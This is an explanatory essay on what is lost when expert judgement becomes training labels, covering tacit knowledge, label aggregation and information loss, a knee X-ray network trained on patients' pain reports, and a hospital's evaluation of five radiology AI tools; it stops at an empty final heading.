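# What is lost when expert judgement is turned into labels and training examples

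## What experts know and what a label records

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems train models on records of expert judgement and test the finished models against such records. For example, a radiologist marks whether a scan shows a tumour, or a lawyer picks the better of two answers to a legal question. The answer recorded for each case is a label. An annotation scheme is the set of permitted labels and the rules for choosing among them. To score a model, developers compare its outputs with reference labels, the labels they treat as correct. Many developers call these ground truth.

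A label records only a small part of an expert's judgement. The radiologist who wrote "tumour" also had some degree of confidence, a few reasons, a memory of similar scans and perhaps a wish for one more image, and the label includes none of these. Some of what is missing would have helped a model, but some of it was the radiologist's own error or habit, which a model may do better without. How much is lost, and whether the loss does any harm, depends partly on the kind of knowledge involved and partly on how it gets from the expert into the data set.

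### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows how to do or recognise but cannot fully state. The best-known statement of the idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to say how and may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to a whole, such as the stroke in a ball game, and merely relies on the particulars that make it up. Turning her attention to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. He thought diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student until she has learnt to apply it at the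 bedside.

Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. An expert's sincere account of her own method can therefore be mistaken as well as incomplete. Polanyi thought the particulars of a skill need not stay hidden, since motion studies can identify some of the movements, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining them.

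Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but may still play badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him. Another maxim about when to use the maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle allowed that one can in principle explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but held that someone can have the explanation and lack the skill.

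A label records an expert's know-what, which is the conclusion they state, but not their know-how, which is the practised skill they use to reach and check it.

However, some unstated knowledge can be put into words. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins called the relational kind "tacit for no deep reason": the knower is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. He held that researchers could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee how to spell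 out the collective kind. In his example, engineers can mechanise much of what a master baker does, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

The distinction affects what a developer can fix in a data set. The developer can add a box to the form for something a doctor noticed but had nowhere to record, but the box will not help if the doctor cannot say what she noticed. Collins warned that the kinds of knowledge look and feel alike until someone puts the knowledge into words, so the developer cannot tell from a gap in the data alone whether a better question would fill it.

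### The expert-systems bottleneck

AI researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s, when many of them built expert systems, programs that reasoned from explicit rules supplied by specialists. The classic example is MYCIN, which advised on infectious diseases. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. A "knowledge engineer" sat with the specialist, drew out such rules and typed them in.

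*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on MYCIN by its builders, describes the hardest step as the first, in which the engineer helps the expert set out the concepts of the field. The words an expert uses with a novice were probably too coarse for solving hard problems. The two then worked through a slow cycle in which the expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases, they discussed whatever had gone wrong, and the expert tried new cases until problems stopped appearing. MYCIN's builders had expected experts to write each rule without looking at the others. But some experts found it hard to put a number on the certainty of a new rule, and it helped them to look at similar rules and judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker.

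*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) estimates that interviews with experts typically produce a few rules per person per day, while a system for a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. At three rules a day, a thousand rules would take more than a working year. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this the bottleneck.

Some of the delay probably had causes other than knowledge that nobody could state. MYCIN's builders spent much of the early years changing the program's code to handle new kinds of rule. They also found that experts corrected the rules more effectively when they worked from a specific case the program had got wrong. In Collins's terms, knowledge that experts can state when given the right prompt is relational.

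Learning from examples promised to make the interview unnecessary, because the expert no longer had to explain anything. She, or a hospital archive, supplied cases with their answers, and a program worked out the rule. Quinlan's program ID3 built decision trees this way from as many as thirty thousand examples. Some researchers claimed better results as well as faster ones. Bloomfield, who examined the case for machine induction, cites a claim by Michalski and Chilausky that rules derived from examples can outperform interview-based rules in practical trials. The approach also suited Polanyi's account of teaching, in which a teacher who points at instances leaves a gap that the pupil must bridge by her own effort. Here the program took the pupil's place.

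Learning from labels has worked well for perception. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, machines became good at recognising faces and voices, tasks for which people have no explicit theory, only once labelled data became plentiful. The same essay criticises the use of data where explicit knowledge already exists. Companies now turn written procedures into data so that a model can relearn them, and researchers have trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules fit in a few lines. Converting expertise into labels can therefore lose knowledge that experts had already stated well.

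The move to examples also did not remove the work of deciding what to write down. MYCIN's builders had hoped for this move, but they thought a program could skip the conceptual stage only if the terminology of the existing records was good enough for solving the problem. That condition is easy to overlook when experts enter a project mainly as a source of labels, which seems to be common. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that involved experts. They found that researchers often left "expert" undefined and tended to use experts, often through annotation, for textbook knowledge, meaning discrete facts that a person can memorise and reproduce.

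### One judgement in five steps

A doctor might examine a patient with a cough and a fever and put the chance of pneumonia at 0.7. Five steps separate that judgement from a trained model, and information can be lost at each.

The record is limited first by what she can describe. Her 0.7 came partly from tapping the patient's chest, which Polanyi described as a delicate skill combining touch and hearing. She will write "dull on the left side" in her notes, and another doctor could not reconstruct the sound from that. Several research groups have measured how much experts leave out when they explain their work, and found that they leave out a lot.

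A label also depends on the evidence in front of the labeller. Suppose that six months later a developer asks the same doctor to label the chest X-ray, without the patient or the notes. From the X-ray alone, she would put the chance at 0.4. Polanyi describes a similar case in which the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking about. More generally, Quinlan noted that if two cases have identical recorded attributes but belong to different classes, no rule that uses only those attributes can tell them apart.

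Then the annotation scheme narrows her answer. The form offers only "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and at 0.4 she ticks "no pneumonia". A box for "uncertain", or a scale from 0 to 100, would have kept more of her judgement, but any fixed list limits what she can record. Polanyi mentions that the British police assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture was only one clue among others.

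The developer also asks two colleagues, and one of them ticks "pneumonia". Combining several people's labels into one is called aggregation. A majority vote gives "no pneumonia" and discards the dissenting label, and experiments have tested how this affects a model trained on the result. In adjudication, the labellers discuss the case until they settle it, which might give either answer. A soft label records a probability or a share of votes for each category, so here it would record one third for pneumonia.

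Finally, the developer decides how to use what she has stored. Even if she kept all three votes, she could still train on the majority label, "no pneumonia". Let q be the probability of pneumonia that a model assigns to this film. Training on the majority label usually means minimising the penalty −log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0. This pushes the model towards a certainty that the doctor never had. Training on the soft label means minimising −⅓ log q − ⅔ log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is one third. In testing against the majority label, a model that gave this patient a 0.7 chance of pneumonia, the same as the doctor's judgement at the bedside, would be marked wrong.

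### Measuring the loss

Information theory supplies a measure for such losses. The entropy of an unknown quantity is the average amount of information, in bits, that a person gains on learning its value. For a disease D that is either present or absent,

H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d),

where the sum runs over the two possibilities. If the disease is present in half of all cases the entropy is 1 bit, the most a yes/no question can have. If it is present in every case the entropy is 0, because there is nothing to find out.

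The mutual information between the disease and a record R is the amount by which the record reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(D; R) = H(D) − H(D | R),

where H(D | R) is the entropy that remains once someone has read the record. Quinlan's program used this quantity to choose its questions. His small worked example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some activity and 5 not, which gives an entropy of 0.940 bits. Learning whether the outlook was sunny, overcast or rainy removes 0.246 bits of it, and learning the temperature removes only 0.029, so the program asks about the outlook first.

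A third result concerns chains. Suppose the expert forms a belief B about the disease, and the label L depends on the disease only through that belief. Then

I(D; L) ≤ I(D; B).

Under the data-processing inequality, no processing of a record, however sophisticated, can add information about the case. If one of the five steps drops information, the later steps cannot restore it unless somebody collects new evidence.

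Suppose an expert gives each patient a probability of disease of 0.95, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.05, each equally often, and her probabilities are accurate, so that 60% of the patients to whom she gives 0.6 have the disease. Half of all patients are ill, so the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing her probability reduces this to 0.629 bits on average, which means it carries about 0.371 bits of information about the disease. Now suppose she must answer yes or no, with the cut at 0.5. The disease rate is 77.5% among the patients she labels "yes", whose probabilities were 0.95 or 0.6, and 22.5% among the rest. The label carries about 0.231 bits, or 62% of what her probability carried.

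Whether the missing 38% matters depends on how someone uses the label. Suppose missing a disease does 4 units of harm and treating a healthy patient does 1. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is 4p without treatment and 1 − p with it, so treating is better when p is above 0.2.

| Expert's probability | Label, cut at 0.5 | Expected cost if untreated | Expected cost if treated | Better action |
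|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 3.8 | 0.05 | treat |
| 0.6 | yes | 2.4 | 0.4 | treat |
| 0.4 | no | 1.6 | 0.6 | treat |
| 0.05 | no | 0.2 | 0.95 | do not treat |

The 0.95 and 0.6 patients both need treatment, so giving them the same label does no harm. But the "no" label covers both the 0.4 patient, who needs treatment, and the 0.05 patient, who doesn't, and a clinic that sees only the label can't tell them apart. If it treats only patients labelled "yes", it leaves the 0.4 patient untreated, which adds an expected loss of 1.0 for that patient, or 0.25 averaged over all four. A clinic that knew the disease rate in the "no" group (0.225, just above the threshold) would do slightly better to treat everybody. It would then treat the 0.05 patient needlessly, which adds an average expected loss of about 0.19.

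If the cut is moved from 0.5 to 0.2, the label groups 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4 as "yes", and every patient gets the right treatment at no extra cost. Yet this label carries about 0.228 bits, slightly less than the 0.231 bits of the label that misdirects treatment. The number of bits lost is therefore a poor guide to harm. A loss matters when the merged cases call for different actions, and that depends on costs the labeller may not know.

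The inequality limits what anyone can recover about a case from that case's label alone. A trained model can still be better than its labels, because it also receives the X-ray and learns from many labels at once. Suppose the doctor reads a thousand films so alike that her belief is 0.4 for every one. If she rounds each time, all thousand labels are "no", and no training method can recover the 0.4 from them. If she wavers and ticks "yes" on about four hundred, the share of "yes" labels matches her belief almost exactly. Managers of labelling projects usually prize consistency, but it can destroy information about the expert's uncertainty that less consistent labels would have kept.

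### Why labellers disagree

When two experts give the same case different labels, at least one of three things has happened.

When experts label the same case differently, one of them may have made a mistake because she misread the film, clicked the wrong box or lacked the training. She would often correct it if shown the case again. The case may instead be ambiguous, so that careful experts could reach different answers from the same evidence. Asking the same people to look harder will not settle such a case, though a further test might. The experts may also apply different standards. Two doctors can agree that the chance of pneumonia is 0.4 and still choose different labels, because one ticks "pneumonia" for anything she would treat and the other only for what she thinks more likely than not. More evidence about the patient's lungs may not resolve this, because they disagree about when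 the label applies. Díaz and Smith cite a study in which different communities of experts gave significantly different annotations for a hate speech data set. Researchers call disagreement that comes from ambiguity or differing standards, rather than carelessness, human label variation.

A two-to-one vote can arise in any of the three situations, so the vote share alone cannot identify the cause. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) treats an annotator's reliability and confidence as separate features of the measurement, and takes the disagreement that would remain among reliable, confident annotators as a sign that the case itself is uncertain. This improves on a bare count but does not account for differences in annotators' standards. The two doctors with different thresholds are both reliable, so their split would count as uncertainty about the patient, although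 they actually differ over what the word "pneumonia" on the form is for.

### Signal or noise

Two opposed readings of dropped information follow, and each has a research tradition behind it.

On one reading, the information a label omits is signal. A model could learn which cases are close from the expert's doubt and the dissenting vote, and which features to trust from the reasons behind an answer. Data perspectivism treats annotations as the opinions of particular people, and its supporters regard the single true label as a myth. In the four-belief example, the difference between 0.4 and 0.05 was signal of this kind, and a patient was harmed because it was removed.

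On the other reading, much of it is noise. Experts tire, copy their teachers' habits and answer differently on different days, and a model trained on a record of all this would learn to imitate it. The older practice of refining guidelines, adjudicating disputes and filtering out doubtful labels rests on this view. Suppose, in the four-belief example, that the expert's 0.6 and 0.4 reflected only her mood, and that half the patients in each of those two groups turned out to be ill. Her four numbers would then carry about 0.357 bits of information about the disease, exactly as much as a coarser record with only "high", "middle" and "low". Merging 0.6 and 0.4 would lose nothing about the disease, and the model would have one less spurious pattern to learn.

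A single experiment can support both readings. Vasilakes and colleagues generated true labels artificially, had ten simulated annotators corrupt them to varying degrees, and tried to recover the originals. Their encoding, which keeps each annotator's confidence and reliability, came closer to the true distribution of labels than a majority vote or a plain soft label did. But discarding the annotations of unreliable annotators improved the results of every method, including theirs. The researchers could score the methods only because they had created the true labels, and they knew of no real data set that records all the kinds of uncertainty they simulated.

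With real experts, the truth has to come from another source. Often the best one is an outcome label, which records what later happened, such as a biopsy result, rather than anyone's opinion. If cases with the same label but different expert doubts have different outcomes, the doubts contained information that the label left out. Many kinds of expert work, including choosing between two well-written answers, have no such outcome to check against.

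## Knee X-rays and the pain that severity grades miss

Osteoarthritis of the knee, a breakdown of the joint, affects about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Doctors usually judge its severity from an X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 4 called the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Patients can also report how much the knee hurts, and researchers can compare those reports with the radiologist's label.

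### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Kellgren and Lawrence published their scale in 1957. It grades a knee by a few signs a radiologist can see on the film: bony spurs at the edges of the joint, a narrower gap between the bones, and hardened bone beneath the cartilage. Grade 0 means none of these signs is present, and grade 1 means they are doubtful. A grade 2 knee has definite spurs and perhaps some narrowing. A grade 3 knee has several spurs and definite narrowing. A grade 4 knee has large spurs, almost no gap, and deformed bone ends. Researchers commonly count grade 2 and above as osteoarthritis.

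The severity grade is a poor guide to pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) found some patients with severe pain in grade 0 knees and others with no pain in grade 4 knees. Yet the grade seems to affect treatment. Formal guidance on knee replacement calls only for some X-ray evidence of damage, but patients with higher grades are more likely to get the operation.

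Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade. Earlier researchers tended to infer that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance stress or social isolation, which would call for psychosocial help rather than surgery. That inference is sound only if the grade captures whatever in the knee causes pain. There was some reason to doubt that it does, because Kellgren and Lawrence developed their scale in white British populations.

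### A network trained on patients' reports

The computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested the inference in a 2021 paper in Nature Medicine. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Patients rated their pain on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than the others on average, a large gap given that the standard deviation of all scores was 16.2.

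Pierson's team trained a neural network on 25,049 radiographs from 2,877 patients and held out 11,320 radiographs from the other 1,295 for testing. The network received only the X-ray. Its main target was the patient's pain score Y, but the team also had it predict 19 readings by radiologists, C₁ to C₁₉, one of which was the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. For each image, training reduced the penalty

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²,

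where Ŷ and Ĉⱼ are the network's predictions and λ sets how much the radiologists' readings count. The experts' labels therefore still guided the network towards medically meaningful features, but they no longer defined the answer.

The team then asked how much of the racial gap would remain among patients whose knees were equally bad. They fitted the regression

pain = a + b × group + c × severity,

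in which b is the gap in pain between two groups at the same severity. With no severity measure b was 10.6 points. It fell to 9.7 with the radiologist's grade as the measure and to 6.1 with the network's prediction. They repeated the comparison for patients with household incomes below $50,000 and for patients without a college degree.

| Gap in pain score | No severity measure | With the grade | With the network | Share the grade accounts for (95% interval) | Share the network accounts for (95% interval) |
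|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% (3 to 16) | 43% (33 to 56) |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% (5 to 29) | 32% (18 to 50) |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% (−1 to 18) | 30% (18 to 44) |

The network also predicted pain in general better than the severity grade did, though neither predicted it well. The grade explained 10% of the variation in pain scores (R-squared 0.10, interval 0.08 to 0.13), and the network explained 16% (R-squared 0.16, interval 0.13 to 0.19).

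### Whether the scale is too coarse or sorts knees badly

The network's continuous output can hold more detail than a five-level grade, but this explains little of its advantage, so a finer scale built on the same signs would probably not match it. Pierson's team tested this by cutting the output into five bins, each holding as many knees as the matching Kellgren-Lawrence grade. R-squared fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, and the binned output still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.7 times before binning. The binned output put a knee in the same category as the radiologist only 49% of the time.

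Each bin held as many knees as the matching grade, so the two five-level labels had the same entropy but grouped different knees together. Most of the loss therefore came from what the scale measures, and adding half-grades would probably have recovered little of it.

The network might still have been using the familiar signs but weighting them differently, for example by counting spurs more heavily than narrowing. To check, Pierson's team added the radiologists' readings to a regression of pain on the network's output, and the coefficient on the output barely changed (0.94 without the readings, 0.95 with them). But this check is limited because radiologists in the Osteoarthritis Initiative had recorded most of the detailed readings only for people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. Those zeros may hide mild signs in knees with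 low severity grades, where unexplained pain is most puzzling.

Radiologists had also scored MRI scans for 22% of the observations. These scans show cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays do not. A summary of the MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap in this subset, while the network accounted for 52% from the X-rays alone. The summary reduced each scan to ten yes-or-no variables, so the annotation scheme may have lost information that the scans contained.

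### Whether the network learned to recognise race

An X-ray can carry information about a patient that is unrelated to her joints. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, discuss earlier work in which networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists do not know how to do. They warn that a network may use race as a shortcut if it is easier to extract than signs of disease. They add that this is hard to detect, because although researchers can often retrain the last layer of a disease network to predict race, doing so shows only that the network's internal features contain the information, not that its disease predictions use it.

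Such a shortcut would inflate the knee network's main result. Suppose the network measured damage accurately but added a few points of predicted pain whenever an X-ray looked like a Black patient's. Those points would account for part of the racial gap in the regression above, so the 43% would overstate how much of the gap comes from the knee.

Pierson's team showed that race could not fully explain the network's predictions. The network predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group they examined, and its output remained a strong predictor after they controlled for all three. Among patients with equal pain at the start, a one-standard-deviation worsening in the output was also associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. A network that combined race with real damage could still pass these checks.

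The team also retrained the network with every Black patient removed from the training set, and compared it with networks trained on five random samples of the same size that included Black patients. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. The others averaged 4.9 times. The team concluded that a diverse training set helps a network find causes of pain that are more common in underserved patients. But a network also needs patients of different races in training to learn a link between race and pain, so the experiment cannot separate these two explanations for the difference. Such a link is less likely to explain the result from the network trained without Black patients, because 97% of its training patients were white and it had little chance to learn one.

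Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, said "The pain is in the knee" in *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. That is too strong for these results. Even if the 43% is entirely genuine, 6.1 of the 10.6 points remain unexplained and could come from parts of the knee that an X-ray does not show or from outside the knee.

### What the difference could mean for surgery

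Black patients in the data had lower odds of having knee surgery than other patients (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.64 to 0.96), despite their greater pain. They had about twice the odds of taking opioids. Pierson's team simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for replacement if it is severely painful and severely damaged (grade 3 or 4). They then replaced the grade with the network's five bins, keeping the total number of knees counted as severely damaged the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

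The team called this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the newly eligible patients would benefit. The rule also depends on a broad definition of severe pain, a score of 86.1 or lower out of 100. Hill and colleagues use almost the same threshold but describe the patients below it only as having symptoms.

### Evidence since 2021

Hill and colleagues trained their own networks on more than 50,000 radiographs from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and obtained an R-squared of 0.14 for pain. Their network flagged just over half of the grade 0 knees with reported pain. At a nearby threshold, a pain score of 90, the classifier caught 62% of the painful knees but also wrongly flagged 39% of the rest. For scores below 50, it was right 96% of the time, but only because such pain is rare. With the standard decision threshold, it found 4 of 472 cases.

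This supports the claim that X-rays contain information about pain beyond the grade, but less strongly than a replication in new patients would, because both teams drew on the same study. Hill and colleagues also did not analyse the results by race. Pierson's team had tested their network on each of the five recruitment sites after training it on the other four. It accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, against 7% for the grade. That is encouraging, but all five sites followed one protocol, and the team said the findings needed validation in independent populations.

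Few studies in this field test models on outside data. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of a related task, predicting how a knee will change over time. All but one had trained models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% had tested a model on outside data. Performance usually dropped in those tests.

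Further evidence on the pattern that Pierson's team set out to explain comes from *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 20,030 patients from the Emory health system in the United States into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, pain was far worse than the grades would suggest. Black patients made up 54% of this group, compared with about 30% of each of the others. Patients in this group also went on to knee replacement more slowly than those in the group with the most advanced damage, even after adjustment for grade and pain. The researchers did not run Pierson's network, so their results cannot show whether the extra pain came from the knee. But the Emory data include X-rays, pain scores and race, which are most of what researchers would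 need to test the network on outside data.

Nobody on either the Pierson or the Hill team could say which features of the X-ray their networks used. One plausible candidate is damage to the cartilage and menisci, which doctors normally need an MRI scan to see. The title of a June 2026 paper by Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, refers to such damage. Another candidate is fluid in the joint, which a radiologist can easily spot on MRI. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* attributes its network's success at predicting pain to this fluid. If the X-ray signal turned out to be as easy to see once somebody pointed it out, it would be relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and a new box on the radiologist's form might capture it.

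### Choosing an outcome

The knee network learned something the severity grade omits because it was trained to predict patients' pain reports instead of radiologists' grades. Outcome labels in general don't depend on the expert's categories. A biopsy result for a suspicious breast scan is another example. A pain report is a slightly unusual outcome label because the patient gives it at about the time of the X-ray rather than years later, but it still lets a network find patterns in the image that no expert has named.

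Pain scores also contain error. According to Hill and colleagues, a patient of this age needs a change of at least 20 points in the pain score before anyone can be confident that it is more than measurement error. If that is the usual 95% limit for the difference between two measurements, the error in one score has a standard deviation of about 20 / (1.96 × √2), or 7.2 points. The overall standard deviation is 16.2, so random error would make up about a fifth of the variance, and a perfect predictor could reach an R-squared of about 0.8. Measurement error thus explains only a small part of why the network's R-squared is as low as 0.16. Most of the remaining variation must come from things the network could not find in the X-ray, inside the knee or outside it. This unexplained variation matters more for advising one patient than for comparing group averages, where individual errors largely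 cancel.

A more serious problem, label-choice bias, arises when the outcome differs from what the developer cares about and the difference depends on a patient's group. Suppose Pierson's team had trained the network to predict who gets a knee replacement. Hospitals record surgery reliably, but who gets it depends on insurance, referral and the surgeon's opinion as well as on the knee. If two groups have equally damaged knees and 40% of one group get surgery but only 30% of the other, an accurate network will learn to give the second group lower scores wherever the image contains clues to group membership. The severity grade would also indirectly affect the labels, because it already influences who gets surgery.

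Developers would have trouble noticing this from the accuracy figures. In the review by Gillani and colleagues, models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases), at 0.87, compared with 0.79 for models that predicted worsening symptoms. The reviewers cautioned that the surgery results reflect factors other than disease, including access to care.

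Two of Pierson's co-authors, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, had earlier helped expose the same fault in a commercial program that picked patients for extra medical support. The program predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

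Pain is a better target than surgery for measuring what the grade misses, but it is not quite the right target for deciding who should have an operation. A surgeon needs to know how much pain the operation would remove, which can be observed only in patients already chosen for surgery.

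## Five diagnostic tools tried out in one hospital

Pierson's team could use patients' reports of their pain to show what the severity grade missed. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic tool rarely has such a check. It has its doctors' opinions and the developer's published score, which measures agreement with the developer's own reference labels. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows the radiology department of a major American hospital through five of these decisions.

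Between January and November 2019 the researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. The 23 managers they studied were doctors, most of whom still read scans daily or weekly alongside their work on AI. The hospital, which the researchers call Urbanside, was considering five machine-learning tools for outlining brain tumours, estimating the age of children's bones, finding cancer on mammograms, classifying lumps on breast ultrasound and picking out urgent chest X-rays. All five had impressive published results but disappointed the managers in pilot studies at the hospital.

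### The published scores

The managers began with each tool's AUC. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case labelled diseased than to a randomly chosen case labelled healthy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists had used the measure for decades to judge scanners and software, and trusted it. The developers of the brain-tumour tool used a Dice score instead, which also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two outlines overlap.

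| Tool | Reported score | Developers' reference labels | Reference labels in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions (Dice) | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines |
| Bone age | 0.989, for a match within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
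| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis |
| Chest triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis |

The developers of the two breast tools also claimed to beat radiologists, by 0.11 for mammograms and about 0.05 for ultrasound.

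The managers next wanted to know how many people had produced the labels, and what qualifications and years of experience they had. One manager said she would trust a bone-age tool more if specialists, rather than newly trained college students, had labelled its data. The managers did not look closely at how the labellers had worked, or what evidence they had used, until after the pilots.

### What the tools and readers did without

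The first results startled the managers. When they projected the brain-tumour tool's outlines on a screen, one manager called them "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. To find out why, the managers compared how each tool reached its answer with how they would have done so themselves.

For the mammogram tool, they found that the readers in the developers' study had not looked at the patients' earlier images. The developers had arranged this so that people and software would work from the same evidence. But according to Lebovitz and colleagues, comparing a new mammogram with old ones is so basic to the job that radiologists regard leaving it out as malpractice.

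The omission matters because a shadow that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. Suppose 1 in 100 old shadows and 1 in 5 new ones are cancer, and the two kinds are equally common and look identical on the current film. A radiologist who has the earlier films can send only the women with new shadows for biopsy. Without those films, even a highly skilled radiologist can only give every woman a risk of about 10%, and her label won't reflect her skill at comparing films.

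A biopsy label does not depend on which films a reader saw, so the managers were most likely talking about the radiologists against whom the developers compared the tool. If so, the restriction put those radiologists at a disadvantage and did not affect the tool's training labels. The margin of 0.11 would then be weak evidence of how the tool compares with radiologists working normally.

The ultrasound tool classified a lump from two cropped images, which a doctor made by drawing a box around the lump in each of two views. It received no clinical history or mammogram, though doctors at the hospital often checked ultrasounds against mammograms. One manager complained that the tool left out clinical variables she thought very important, and another complained that it ignored the "art" of managing a patient's case. The record contained the picture of the lump and its eventual diagnosis, but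 nothing about how a doctor gathers and weighs other evidence.

The managers' main worry about the bone-age tool was which standard it had been trained to follow. A radiologist estimates bone age by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a series of pictures in an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases and methods. One manager wondered whether the developers had used a different standard from the one his colleagues had learned. If so, the tool could reproduce its labels accurately and still be wrong by the hospital's standard. Averaging three radiologists' estimates would not reveal this, because an average does not record which atlas or method each radiologist used.

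Doctors also have several accepted standards for outlining brain tumours, and they choose among them according to the purpose of the scan. The managers discovered how much this mattered when they inspected one of their own reference outlines. It met the department's protocol, but they disliked its patchy centre and described very different ways they would have drawn it. A stored outline doesn't record why the doctor chose that border.

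Purpose also mattered for the chest tool, which labelled X-rays with one of 14 diseases and marked them "normal" or "abnormal". The hospital wanted to use the second label to move urgent patients up the queue. Before the pilot, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", presumably because the condition on its own rarely makes a scan urgent. Nobody had changed their mind about what the X-rays showed. A radiologist makes this adjustment without comment when she knows why somebody is asking, but the developers had fixed the labels before they knew what Urbanside would use them for.

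Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the published scores measured know-what but not know-how. They draw a comparison with the law on medical errors, under which a radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend herself by showing that she followed her profession's procedures, such as consulting the right images. The profession accepts that careful work sometimes gives a wrong answer. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish careful errors from careless ones, because it counts only whether the final answers match.

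### Why three tools went forward

The managers chose the brain-tumour, bone-age and chest tools for further work. They could not say how accurate any of the tools was, but they had a clearer idea of what consequences an error would have and what the hospital would do without the tools.

The existing way of measuring brain tumour growth was so poor that one manager thought "almost anything would be an improvement", and she was prepared to accept a tool with some error. The managers also hoped that the brain and bone-age tools would help them improve methods that had no settled standard and would save time, although the pilots had not measured speed.

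The chest tool would only reorder the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray as usual, so a false alarm would do little harm as long as the tool didn't miss urgent patients. The head of the department had already approved the tool, which also helped.

The future of the two breast tools was less certain. Their outputs bore directly on a diagnosis of cancer, and the managers could not tell whether the tools would improve on what radiologists already did. In the mammogram pilot, the managers found many cases where the tool was wrong and many others where the radiologist was wrong. A better test would have needed biopsies or at least a year of follow-up. The ultrasound tool also seemed to slow doctors down because they had to draw the boxes.

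The three tools whose developers had relied entirely on expert opinion went forward, while the two with biopsy results among their labels stalled. The managers gave less weight to better reference labels than to the job they had in mind for a tool and the quality of the method it would replace.

### How much the labels explain

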